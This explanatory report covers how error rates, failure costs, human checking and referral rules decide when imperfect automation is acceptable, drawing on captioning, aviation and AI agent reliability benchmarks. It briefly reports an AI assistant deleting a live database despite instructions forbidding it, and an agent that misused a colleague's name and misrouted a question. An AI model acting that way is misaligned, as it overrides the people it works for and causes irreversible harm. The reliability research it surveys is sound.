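# When imperfect automation is good enough: quality thresholds, reliability and the cost of failure, with evidence from aviation

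## Quality, error rates and the cost of failure: the basic ideas

Automation means giving a machine work that a person would otherwise do. The machine is often cheaper than the person and often worse at the job, and people accept the lower quality in some kinds of work but not in others. Speech-recognition software that captions live television, for example, makes roughly one mistake for every six words, and many viewers still find the captions useful. An automatic landing system flies an airliner down the approach and onto the runway while the pilots supervise. A system that touched down in the right place 9,999 times out of 10,000 would still fall far short of what European regulators require.

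Thompson, Waller and colleagues (2026), in *Are Caption Metrics Broken?*, showed clips of American live television to 216 people, most of them deaf or hard of hearing. They measured word error rate, the number of missing, wrong and added words divided by the number of words spoken. The software's captions had an average error rate of 17.2 percent. Viewers gave them 5.2 points out of 7 when the text kept pace with the sound and 4.8 when it ran two seconds behind, a typical lag for live speech recognition. The broadcasters' own captions, most of them probably made by human captioners, had an error rate of 33.8 percent and scored 5.1 when in step with the sound. Delay lowered scores far more than the additional errors did. With the 7 to 12 seconds of lag that viewers usually get at home, the broadcasters' captions dropped to 3.7.

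Just over half of the participants said they were frustrated with live captions in general, and the US National Association of the Deaf has petitioned for rules on automatic captioning. But a flawed caption is usually better than none. *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions* (2024) points out that the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines require captions but don't set a clear level of accuracy.

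The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does set numerical limits for landings. Its *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022) allows an average probability of one in a million for each of three outcomes: touching down less than 60 metres past the start of the runway, touching down beyond 823 metres, and landing with the outer wheels more than 21 metres from the centre line of a runway 45 metres wide, which would leave them 1.5 metres from the edge. The limit is one in ten million for a wing tip, engine or propeller touching the ground before the wheels. A system that landed too short once in 10,000 landings would exceed the limit for short landings by a factor of 100.

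The difference is in the consequences of a mistake. A viewer who reads "tick tock" where the presenter said TikTok, as happened in one of the clips, loses a moment at most. An aircraft that veers off the side of the runway at speed can kill people, and the landing can't be undone.

### What "60 percent as good" can mean

In this report, a "60 percent substitute" is an automated replacement that is clearly worse than the person it replaces. The number is only shorthand, and it is ambiguous because it could describe three quite different machines.

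A quality of 60 percent may mean that 60 percent of the outputs are right. Suppose a firm has 100 routine letters to translate, each of which would take a human translator ten minutes. It buys a program that gets 60 of them right and 40 badly wrong, with nothing on the page to show which. A translator then has to check every letter, and the time saved depends on how long each check takes. If a check takes two minutes, checking all the letters and redoing the bad ones takes 600 minutes instead of 1,000. If a check takes six minutes, the whole job takes 1,000 minutes and the program saves no time.

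It may instead mean that every output is 60 percent as good, with all 100 letters accurate but clumsy. Checking for bad letters then achieves nothing, because there are none. The firm can polish every letter, or send the clumsy versions to readers who only need the gist and keep the translator for letters where style matters.

The program may instead cover only 60 percent of the tasks. It translates the 60 letters in French as well as a person would and returns the 40 in Finnish untouched. The translator then does the Finnish letters, in 400 minutes, without looking at the French ones. This works only if someone knows which letters the program can translate and the program leaves the rest alone. If it attempts the Finnish letters and botches them, it is again a program that is wrong 40 percent of the time.

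Real systems mix these kinds of imperfection. The automatic captions contained scattered wrong words, and many also lacked speaker labels and proper punctuation, a general shortfall that correcting the wrong words would not fix. Automatic landing is closer to partial coverage. EASA has the manufacturer examine the system across a range of winds, weights and flap settings and limit its use where necessary. The pilots land the aircraft themselves outside those limits.

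### Error rate, severity, exposure and reliability

An error rate is the share of opportunities on which a system goes wrong. A failure mode is a particular way of going wrong. For example, a caption can drop a word, swap it for another, arrive late or lose track of who is speaking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses "error" and "failure" more narrowly when it certifies aircraft equipment. Its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines a failure as an occurrence after which a part no longer works as intended, and an error as a person's mistake or omission in flying, maintaining or designing the aircraft. Such errors may cause failures, but the FAA does not count them as failures.

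Severity is how much harm a failure does, and a plain error rate doesn't measure it. Word error rate gives a missing "the" the same weight as a missing name. Under an alternative measure called NER, trained evaluators grade each mistake by its seriousness and take punctuation and speaker labels into account. They regard a score of 98 out of 100 as good. When Thompson and colleagues applied both measures, the software had about half the broadcasters' word error rate but a slightly lower NER score, 94.3 against 95.3. At least part of this reversal probably comes from missing speaker labels and punctuation rather than from the severity of the errors.

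Only 4 of the 70 automatically captioned clips reached 98 on that scale, and only 11 of the broadcasters' clips did. Yet viewers rated both kinds about 5 out of 7 when the timing was right. These ratings are understandable, because a deaf viewer's alternative to a mediocre caption is often no words at all. When deciding whether to use something, the quality threshold that matters is the lowest quality at which using it is better than not using it.

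Exposure is how often, or for how long, people are open to a failure. According to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), landing takes up about 1 percent of a 90-minute flight but accounted for 35 percent of fatal accidents from 2016 to 2025, while cruise takes up 57 percent of the flight and accounted for 10 percent. On these rounded figures, a minute of landing carries about 200 times the risk of a minute of cruise, so automating the landing is much harder to justify than automating altitude control. EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.101 Applicability* (2022) requires automatic landing to be no less safe than manual landing, and it forbids applicants for certification to lower the failure probabilities on the grounds that only some landings are automatic.

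Capability is what a system can do on average or at its best. Reliability is how consistently and predictably it does it, and how bounded the harm is when it fails. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, take this distinction from safety engineering and apply it to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by acting on files, databases or customer accounts. They split reliability into four parts:

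- consistency, meaning the same behaviour when the same task comes round again;
- robustness, meaning steady performance when the wording of a request or the surrounding software changes;
- predictability, meaning confidence that matches the real chance of success;
- safety, which they use narrowly for limits on the harm that failures do.

Two agents can each succeed on 90 percent of tasks, even if one always fails on the same kind of request and the other fails at random. With the first agent, an employer can send that kind of request to a person and leave the rest to the agent. With the second, the employer can only check everything or accept the losses.

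To assess safety, Rabanser and colleagues multiply the chance of a violation by its expected severity. The same calculation can show how costly a failure can be before a cheap substitute no longer saves money. They leave the result out of their overall reliability score because, they argue, an average would hide the case of an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1 percent.

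### Nines, and what they count

Engineers often express reliability in nines. Two nines means 99 percent, three means 99.9 percent, and each additional nine cuts the failure rate by 90 percent.

If 99.99 percent of flights in 2025 had avoided a fatal accident, a success rate known as "four nines", there would have been nearly 500 times as many fatal accidents as there were. The International Air Transport Association (IATA) counted 38.7 million flights that year. At four nines, about 3,870 of them would have had a fatal accident, or between ten and eleven every day. The actual number was eight, which is a success rate of about 99.99998 percent. That count is small and varies from year to year, but the average for 2021 to 2025, one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, rounds to the same percentage.

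A success rate means little unless we know what counts as a failure. A rate of 99.99 percent would be very good for delivering suitcases on time, but not for avoiding fatal accidents. Even fatal accidents can be counted differently. For 2025, Boeing lists three and IATA lists eight. Boeing covers only larger jets, whereas IATA's eight include four turboprops. Boeing also left out the crash of Air India flight 171, in which 241 people on board died, because the official occurrence category was still "unknown or undetermined" when the summary was published.

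The unit matters too. A word error rate of 17.2 percent may sound tolerable, but if the mistakes fell independently, only about 15 percent of ten-word sentences would come through clean. (Mistakes probably bunch together around unfamiliar names and noisy passages, so the true share should be higher.)

Aviation rates are expressed per flight or per flight hour. The FAA normally calculates the hourly rate by dividing the chance of a failure on a typical flight by the length of that flight. Boeing's totals for 2025 are 33.1 million departures and 78.3 million flight hours, or about 2.4 hours per flight. A fault with a one-in-a-million chance per landing therefore has a rate of about 0.42 in a million per flight hour on an average flight and 0.1 in a million on a ten-hour flight, although the equipment and the landing are the same. A per-flight rate suits dangers that occur once a flight, while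 an hourly rate suits those that build up with time in the air.

### Safety-critical uses and three questions

An application is usually called safety-critical if its failure can kill or seriously injure people. The FAA defines a safety-critical function more strictly, as one whose failure when the aircraft needs it would be catastrophic, meaning multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft.

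The label applies to the use rather than the technology. On the same airliner, the FAA sets no limit on how often the passenger entertainment may fail, since that should have "no safety effect", while a failure that would prevent a safe landing must be so improbable that nobody expects it in the whole service life of that aircraft type. The captions on a seat-back film can be as poor as the airline's customers will tolerate, but the screen must not catch fire or expose passengers to high voltage, because those failures of the same device are far more severe.

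Three questions sort most cases: what does a failure cost, can someone catch it in time, and can someone undo it?

How much an error matters depends on who relies on the output and for what. When captioning software mishears a number, a sports viewer can ignore the mistake, but a deaf patient reading captions at a doctor's appointment could see the wrong dose for a drug.

Catching a failure takes a visible sign, someone watching, and enough time to act. In a caption, "tick tock" is easy to spot as an error, but "flour" for "flower" may go unnoticed, especially by a viewer who cannot compare the text with the sound. The FAA calls a failure latent if nothing detects or signals it when it happens. It counts exposure from when the part was last known to be working until it is next known to be working, so a failed backup system remains a hazard until someone tests it. A pilot who sees an automatic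 approach going wrong can climb away and try again, but near the ground may have only seconds to decide.

How reliable an AI agent needs to be depends largely on whether a person reviews its work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues credit such review with the wide adoption of coding assistants that still make mistakes. They write that an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful when a person reviews its work and unacceptable when it works alone.

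Whether anyone can undo a failure depends on what it has already affected. A programmer who breaks a file can restore yesterday's version, but that option doesn't exist for a letter that a customer has already read. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a news summary of research by the AI company Anthropic on its coding agent, describes most of the agent's actions as low-risk and reversible, but says a tiny fraction, such as messages to outside recipients, are not. Undoing a failure often requires preparation beforehand. Rabanser and colleagues list an incident in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. The damage from such a deletion depends largely on whether anyone has kept a recent backup.

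## Theory: how the cost of a failure sets the acceptable error rate

Suppose a person does a task for $50 and gets 1 percent of cases wrong, while a machine does it for $1 and gets 40 percent wrong. If an error costs $10, the average cost per task, including errors, is $50.10 for the person and $5 for the machine. If an error costs $1,000, the average is $60 for the person and $401 for the machine. Whether the machine's 40 percent error rate is acceptable here depends on how much an error costs.

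Decision theorists call these averages expected costs. To get one, multiply each possible cost by its probability and add up the results.

### The break-even loss

The person and the machine cost the same when

machine cost + machine error rate × loss per error = human cost + human error rate × loss per error.

Solving for the loss gives the break-even loss, the cost per failure above which the cheaper but more error-prone option stops being worth using:

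break-even loss = (human cost − machine cost) / (machine error rate − human error rate).

In the example this is $49 divided by 0.39, or about $126. The loss has to include everything an error causes, such as wasted work, refunds, lost customers and injuries. The formula assumes that the machine's errors are on average as severe as the person's. If they are worse, the calculation needs separate loss figures for the machine and the person.

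If the machine improves until it is wrong 1.1 percent of the time, the break-even loss rises to $49,000, so the machine is worth using for most office work. But if a failure costs $5 million, the machine's one extra error per thousand tasks, compared with a person, costs an average of $5,000 per task, far more than the $49 it saves.

The same formula gives the quality threshold when the loss is known. The machine's error rate may exceed the person's by at most the saving divided by the loss. The machine may be wrong 5.9 percent of the time if each error loses $1,000, but if each loses $5 million, it may make only about one more error than the person in every 100,000 tasks.

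Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, does the same calculation using minutes as the unit. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks saves time overall only if each extra error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later. Lijo borrows the idea from health economists, who divide the extra cost of a treatment by the extra health it brings and let others decide whether the price is worth paying.

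Some measures of AI's value leave out the cost of errors. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) divides the cost of one attempt by the chance that it succeeds, which gives the average cost of one right answer. In the example, that is $1.67 for the machine and about $50.50 for the person, so the machine looks 30 times cheaper. The comparison is fair only when someone can recognise a wrong answer at no cost and try again.

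Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, assign a dollar cost to each mistake, which they call the price of error. They suggest perhaps $1 for a search engine in an online shop and more than $100 for medical note-taking. When they compared six language models on hard mathematics problems, the slower and more expensive "reasoning" models were worth using once a mistake cost more than one cent, or more than $10 if each minute of waiting also cost $10. They conclude that firms automating meaningful work should usually pay for the most capable model, since errors are likely to cost far more than running it.

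### Paying someone to check

A machine becomes useful at higher stakes if someone checks its work. Suppose a check costs $5 and catches 95 percent of errors, and a person then redoes each faulty case correctly for $50. The error rate falls from the machine's 40 percent to 2 percent, which is still twice the human rate. To match the human rate, the check would have to catch 97.5 percent of errors.

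Each task now costs $1 for the machine, $5 for the check and $19 for repairs (38 percent of cases at $50), or $25 in all. The break-even loss against the person is $2,500 ($25 divided by 0.01), about 20 times what it was without the check.

However, the firm could also check the person's work. If the same check catches 95 percent of human errors, the comparison looks like this:

| Arrangement | Cost per task before losses | Errors left | Cheapest when an error costs |
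|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | $1 | 40% | less than about $63 |
| Machine, then check | $25 | 2% | about $63 to $1,560 |
| Person alone | $50 | 1% | never |
| Person, then check | $55 | 0.05% | more than about $1,560 |

Comparing a checked machine with an unchecked person therefore flatters the machine. The upper limit for the checked machine is about $1,560, not $2,500.

In practice the checker also decides how long to spend looking for errors. Lijo models this with a rule from search theory, in which each further minute finds a fixed fraction of the remaining errors. In one example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to deal with if it is missed. Another minute of checking saves more time than it takes, on average, until the remaining error rate falls to 5/590, or about 0.85 percent.

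It follows that a better machine makes the work faster but no more accurate, until it is good enough that checking stops being worthwhile. The best checking time is about 19 minutes for a machine that is wrong 40 percent of the time and about 8 minutes for one that is wrong 4 percent of the time, but 0.85 percent of the work is left faulty in both cases. Making errors easier to find, for example by having the machine cite its sources, does reduce the number that are missed.

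The model also estimates the time lost by trusting a machine too much. A checker who believes the machine is ten times more accurate than it is saves about 12 minutes per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall, once someone has dealt with the extra errors. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer checking AI-written briefs against company filings. When told that the drafts contained a tenth of their actual errors, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5 percent of briefs instead of none. The test used a single AI model, so it is not evidence about people. The results also partly contradicted the theory, because the reviewer tended to check everything or nothing instead of changing gradually as predicted.

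Checking limits how much time automation can save. If giving the instructions, waiting and checking take a quarter of the time the job takes by hand, even a perfect machine cannot make the checked job more than four times faster. People able to check the work may also be scarce. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) includes how long an error can stay hidden in the cost of verification. A venture capitalist, for instance, may need years to find out whether an investment decision was sound, even if the proposal takes little time to read.

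### Referring doubtful cases to a person

Having a person handle only the doubtful cases is often cheaper. This requires the machine to report how likely each answer is to be right. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a paper on pattern recognition, set out the best rule for deciding which cases to refer to a person, now known as Chow's rule after the paper's author.

If the machine is right with probability p, acting on its answer has an expected loss of (1 − p) × error cost. Referring the case costs a fixed amount. Acting is therefore the better choice only if

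p ≥ 1 − (referral cost / error cost).

If referring a case to a person costs $50, 60 percent confidence is enough for the machine to decide the case itself when an error costs $125, but the threshold rises to 99.999 percent when an error costs $5 million. Referral is never worthwhile if an error costs less than $50.

The 99.999 percent figure assumes that the person never makes a mistake. If the person is wrong 1 percent of the time, referring a $5 million case costs $50 plus an expected $50,000 in human error, and the threshold falls to about 99 percent. At high stakes the referral fee hardly matters, and the decision should go to the person or the machine, whichever is less likely to be wrong on that case. The cost of a referral can also vary from case to case, as *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows. For example, an expert may cost far more at night.

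A machine that is often wrong can still be useful if its confidence scores show which tasks to refer to a person. Suppose the machine that is right on 60 percent of tasks reports full confidence on exactly those and none on the others. The firm refers the other 40 percent at $50 each, so the average cost per task is $21. Only the person makes errors, on 1 percent of the referred tasks, or 0.4 percent of all tasks. This arrangement is cheaper and more accurate than using the person alone, so it is the better choice however much an error costs. If the same machine reports 60 percent confidence on every task, the firm must either accept all its answers or refer every task.

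Chow's rule depends on calibrated confidence, meaning that when the machine reports 90 percent confidence, for example, it is right 90 percent of the time. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule is no longer the best one when the estimated probabilities contain errors. Overconfidence does more damage when errors are expensive. If a machine reports 60 percent confidence but is right half the time, its expected loss on a $125 error is $62.50, only $12.50 more than the cost of a referral. If an error costs $5 million and the machine reports 99.999 percent confidence but is right 99.9 percent of the time, the expected loss is $5,000, a hundred times the cost of a referral.

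The machine's confidence only has to be accurate enough to put each case on the correct side of the threshold. If the threshold is 80 percent, it makes no difference whether the true figure is 88 or 96, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. But a threshold of 99.999 percent is hard to test. Showing with 95 percent confidence that an error rate is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 cases without an error, by a standard statistical rule that Lijo uses.

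Researchers now apply Chow's rule to language models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that tests state a confidence threshold and a matching penalty, such as a threshold of 90 percent and a loss of nine points for each wrong answer. If a right answer earns one point and declining earns none, a model scores best by answering only when it is more than 90 percent likely to be right. But *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that such scoring gives a model an incentive without ensuring that it can estimate its chance of success accurately. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026), which studies AI agents that query medical databases, therefore calibrates the agent's confidence before applying the threshold.

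### Chains of steps

A small error rate per step can become a large one per task. If a task has 100 steps, each succeeds 99 percent of the time, and any failure spoils the result, the chance of completing the task is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. The chance falls below half by the 69th step. For the whole task to succeed 99 percent of the time, each step must succeed 99.99 percent of the time.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a similar rule fitted the results of AI agents on a set of research-engineering tasks. Each agent behaved as if it had a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need to do the task. An agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks, and would reach 99 percent only on tasks of about 52 seconds or less. Ord cautions that nobody knows whether the pattern holds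 for other kinds of task.

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) builds an economic theory on the same multiplication. It is named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, a product requires several tasks, and a worker's quality at a task is the share of the product's value that remains after the worker's mistakes. Leaving out capital, expected output is proportional to the qualities of all the tasks multiplied together. Quantity can't replace quality in the model, so two mediocre chefs can't substitute for one good chef.

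Suppose ten people at $50 each make a product, and each works at a quality of 0.99. On average the product keeps 90 percent of its full value. If a $1 machine with a quality of 0.6 takes over one task, the product keeps only 55 percent. The $49 saving covers this loss only if the product's full value is less than about $138. But a product that takes $500 of labour must be worth at least $500, or nobody would make it. The machine might do well in a one-step job and still not be worth using in this one, because its mistakes also waste the other nine people's work.

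The cost of a mistake also depends on when in the process it happens. If workers can spot a spoiled item before working on it further, late mistakes cost the most because more work has already gone into the item. Kremer's example is Rembrandt's studio, where assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure before Rembrandt painted the face and hands. By this reasoning, an error-prone machine belongs at the start of a process, with an inspection straight after it.

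Early errors can do more damage when no one inspects the work. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an AI model to trace the origin of the error in 95 failed runs of AI agent systems. In the median run, the error entered 18 percent of the way through. In 72 percent of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in most of those runs no agent acted on it. One agent needed information from a colleague, Alex Turner. It gave its own account that name, sent the question to someone else, and waited the remaining 81 turns for an answer.

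#### When the multiplication misleads

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, change one assumption in Kremer's model and get a much better result for weak machines. In their version, a single worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks, so automating one leaves more time for the others. An essay on the Substack aleximas, *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, uses a version of the model in which a task's quality is proportional to the time the worker spends on it. With ten tasks, automating one gives each of the other nine 11 percent more time. This multiplies their combined quality by about 2.6, so a machine only 60 percent as good as the worker at its one task would still raise output by 55 percent.

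The gain from freeing up the worker is greatest in ordinary work of middling quality and smallest where people are already close to perfect. A consultant's report may well get better with more time, but a step that already succeeds 99 percent of the time can't become 11 percent more successful.

Steps in real chains also don't fail independently. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 AI models on sequences of connected software tasks. Multiplying the success rates of the individual tasks predicted that the models would complete 41 percent of the 20-task sequences. They completed 74 percent, excluding sequences that no model could pass. Part of the difference comes from the grading, which did not re-examine every intermediate task. Wan and colleagues also suggest that a model that handles the early tasks in a sequence tends to handle the later ones, which would concentrate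 failures in fewer sequences and leave more sequences free of errors.

Automating an unreliable chain of steps can still save time if the final output is quick to check. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a worker who lets an AI perform several steps, checks only the final output, and starts again if it is wrong. The expected checking time is the time for one check divided by the chance that the whole chain succeeds. In one example, three steps succeed with probabilities of 0.95, 0.3 and 0.9, so the whole chain succeeds about 26 percent of the time. If each check takes 4 units of time, the expected total is 15.6 units, against 35.4 if the worker does the first two steps by hand. Automating the second step saves time even though it fails 70 percent of the time, because doing it by hand would interrupt the chain. This result holds only if the check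 catches every failure and failed attempts do no lasting harm.

### Why a less reliable AI can give better joint results

The calculations so far treat the person's error rate as fixed, but people may put in less effort when a machine usually does the work. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models this with a firm that wants to find the best of several projects. An AI finds it with probability E. A worker finds it with a probability that depends on effort, which the worker would rather avoid. If the AI has the final say, the worker's effort matters only when the AI misses the best project, so a better AI gives the worker less reason to try.

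In the simplest case, where the worker and the firm want the same project and effort becomes steadily more tiring, the worker succeeds with probability 1 − E. The chance that at least one of them finds the project is then

E + (1 − E)² = 1 − E + E².

The joint result equals 1 when there is no AI, because the worker then makes a full effort, and also when the AI is perfect. It is lowest, at 0.75, when the AI succeeds half the time. An AI that succeeds 60 percent of the time gives 0.76, so the firm would do better without it. Raising the AI's success rate from 10 to 40 percent would lower the joint result from 0.91 to 0.76.

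Athey and colleagues conclude that a firm may prefer a less reliable AI than it could build, or may leave the final decision to a worker even when the AI would decide better. They also describe an "antagonistic" AI, whose recommendations the worker dislikes enough to put effort into finding an alternative. These conclusions hold only if the worker's effort responds strongly to the AI's quality and the worker's interests are close enough to the firm's; otherwise, a better AI always helps.

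The model exaggerates by assuming that people always succeed when they work alone, which few do. It also leaves out the most dangerous kind of failure, a confident wrong answer, because its AI either finds the right project or reports nothing. Unlike a missing answer, a confident wrong one gives a person no signal that effort is needed. The basic idea does have some experimental support. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua found that recruiters with a better AI judged job applications less accurately than recruiters with a worse one.

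Deliberately making a machine less accurate seems a poor remedy where failures are severe, since the worker will still miss some of the added errors. A firm could instead reward careful checking or plant known errors to see whether people notice them. Workers also need to maintain their skill. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) considers what happens when people have to take over from a failed automated checker. In its model, a better automated checker can reduce the everyday value of human skill, so an organisation may let that skill decline until an outage makes it necessary, though training can prevent the decline.

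### Objections to expected cost

The average cost of errors is a suitable guide for a firm that repeats a task thousands of times and can survive every error. Suppose a machine saves $49 per task but causes a $40 million loss once in a million tasks. The expected loss is $40 per task, so the average net saving is $9. But a firm that performs 100,000 tasks a year and cannot absorb a $40 million loss would have about a 10 percent chance of bankruptcy each year, and a 63 percent chance over ten years. Kremer avoids this problem by assuming that firms are indifferent to risk.

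A defender of expected cost can reply that dollars need not all count equally. The firm can treat bankruptcy as worse than the sum it loses, or buy insurance to replace a rare, disastrous loss with a regular premium. This reply works well for losses that money can repair, but much less well for deaths, which compensation cannot undo.

Irreversible losses also remove the chance to learn. A firm can try a translation program for a month, count the complaints and cancel the subscription, but it can't do the same with a system whose first failure kills people. The expected-cost calculation can include the value of being able to change course, though this is hard to estimate and easy to leave out.

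If a loss has no upper limit, the formula stops being useful, because even the smallest increase in the error rate outweighs any saving. Defenders of the formula reply that most disasters, including air crashes, are terrible but limited. They also argue that if a person could cause the same unlimited loss, the saving no longer matters and the choice depends only on whether the person or the automation is less likely to cause it. This second reply is sound in principle, but it requires comparing two very small probabilities, often with little evidence about either.

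Expected cost can also leave out harm to other people. Zellinger and Thomson estimate the cost of a wrong medical diagnosis from malpractice claims. They take an average payout of $500,000 and calculate that about one diagnostic error in 1,500 leads to a claim, which gives $333 per error. This is roughly what an error costs the doctor or the insurer, and it excludes harm to patients who never sue. At $333 per error, the $49 saving from the earlier example would allow the machine to make 15 more errors per 100 cases than the doctor. If the average harm to patients were $10,000, the same saving would allow only one more error in about 200 cases.

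Liability law or regulation can make the firm pay for every harm, whoever suffers it. This corrects the calculation but doesn't settle whether the trade is fair. Enough $49 savings will still outweigh a death, even if the person who dies never agreed to the risk and got none of the savings. Defenders of such trades can point out that refusing them all would also rule out human drivers, surgeons and pilots, who kill people by mistake too.

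A common compromise is to limit the risk first and reduce costs only within that limit. EASA's maximum probabilities for automatic landing work this way, because an airline can't exceed them even if doing so would save money. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) applies a similar idea to office work. An organisation sets a quality requirement, and the method automates as many tasks as that requirement allows. Referring every task to an expert always meets the requirement, but then nothing is automated.

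Finally, copies of a machine can all fail together. If 1,000 pharmacists each make a dosing error on 1 percent of days, about ten patients a day get a wrong dose. If 1,000 copies of a program share a fault that appears on one day in a hundred, all 1,000 make an error on that day and none do on the other 99. The average is the same, but a health service that can treat ten patients given a wrong dose may not be able to treat 1,000 at once.

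This common-cause failure also weakens checking. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (Zellinger and Liu, 2025) reports that small and large language models tend to make errors on the same questions, so one model may be a poor check on another. In the example with the 40 percent error rate, suppose half of the machine's errors come from a misunderstanding that the checker shares, so it misses them. If it catches 95 percent of the other errors, 21 percent of all outputs would still be wrong, compared with 2 percent if it caught 95 percent of all errors.

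An expected-cost calculation can allow for this if it covers the whole fleet rather than one task at a time. Defenders can add that shared faults are easier to fix, since one software update can correct every copy, while people have to learn from their mistakes one by one. But the risk of a shared fault is hard to estimate beforehand. If a thousand copies run for a year without trouble, that provides plenty of evidence about independent errors but very little about a shared fault that only unusual conditions would trigger.

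## Benchmark tests: average success and dependable success in AI agents

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. The usual score is the share of tasks a system gets right, which is an average. An employer considering an AI agent for work also needs to know how its failures are spread, because two agents with the same score can differ greatly in usefulness.

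In the earlier example, two agents each succeed on 90 percent of requests. One has a single blind spot that a person can cover, and the other fails at random. The agent that fails at random has a 59 percent chance (0.9^5) of completing the same task five times in a row.

Researchers measure success over repeated attempts with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all of them do. The random agent has a pass@5 of 99.999 percent and a pass^5 of 59 percent, while the agent with one blind spot scores 90 percent on both. Pass@k suits a programmer who can run five versions of a program against a test and keep one that works, but an airline with five customers entitled to the same refund needs pass^k.

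Real agents fall in between. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 on software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, its chance of five straight successes on a randomly chosen task would be about 34 percent. An agent with the same average success rate that failed purely at random would have a 3 percent chance.

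### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University devised twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They applied these measures to agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest models included GPT-4 Turbo, and the newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

The agents worked through two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench (tau-bench), the agent acts as an airline customer service representative, talks to a simulated customer, and issues refunds or changes bookings in a database. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26. Removing the faulty tasks made nearly all the agents look more predictable and safer. When the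 answer key is wrong, an agent that confidently gives the right answer is marked as overconfident.

Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in each model's word choice where the model allowed it, so any remaining variation came from sources such as rounding in the computer's arithmetic. They also tried five rewordings of each task, gave the agent's tools a 20 percent chance of failing, and changed details such as date formats and the names of data fields. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was. A separate AI model checked the records of the runs for broken rules.

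#### How the scores work

Outcome consistency measures whether repeated attempts at a task end the same way. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, the score for that task is

(2p − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. Five successes out of five give 1, and so do five failures. Four out of five give 0.36 and three out of five give 0.04. Of the two imaginary agents above, the one with a blind spot would score 1, and the random one would average about 0.71 over five attempts.

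An earlier version of the formula mistakenly gave a task a score of zero unless all five attempts ended the same way. As a result, *New Paper*, an essay by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan on the draft study, reported outcome consistency of only 30 to 75 percent. The corrected scores are higher.

Robustness is the success rate under changed conditions divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1. An agent that succeeds on 80 percent of the original tasks and 60 percent of the reworded ones scores 0.75.

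Predictability includes calibration and discrimination. Calibration compares an agent's stated confidence with its actual success. Discrimination is the chance that the agent reported more confidence on a randomly chosen success than on a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. An agent that succeeds on 70 percent of its tasks and reports 70 percent confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

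The safety score is

1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of a violation).

The rules for τ-bench, for example, forbid unauthorised changes to bookings and require the agent to check the customer's identity and charge the right amount. A low-severity violation has a weight of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1. If a task involves several violations, only the worst counts.

These weights are much closer together than real losses often are. One severe violation lowers the score as much as four minor ones, so an agent that commits a minor violation on 4 percent of tasks scores 0.99, as does one that commits a severe violation on 1 percent. Yet exposing a customer's private data could do far more harm than four small slips. Anyone using the score for a real decision would need to replace the weights with estimates of the actual losses.

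### Uneven progress

The study's online dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, lists scores for all 15 agents. The least accurate succeeded on 16.7 percent of tasks and the most accurate on 80 percent. On every measure below, 1 is the best possible score.

| Measure | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent | Range across all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same outcome on every attempt | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.55–0.87 |
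| Same order of actions | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58–0.78 |
| Robustness to tool failures | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81–1.00 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.76–0.96 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.36–0.93 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.54–0.75 |
| Tasks without a violation | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.67–0.99 |

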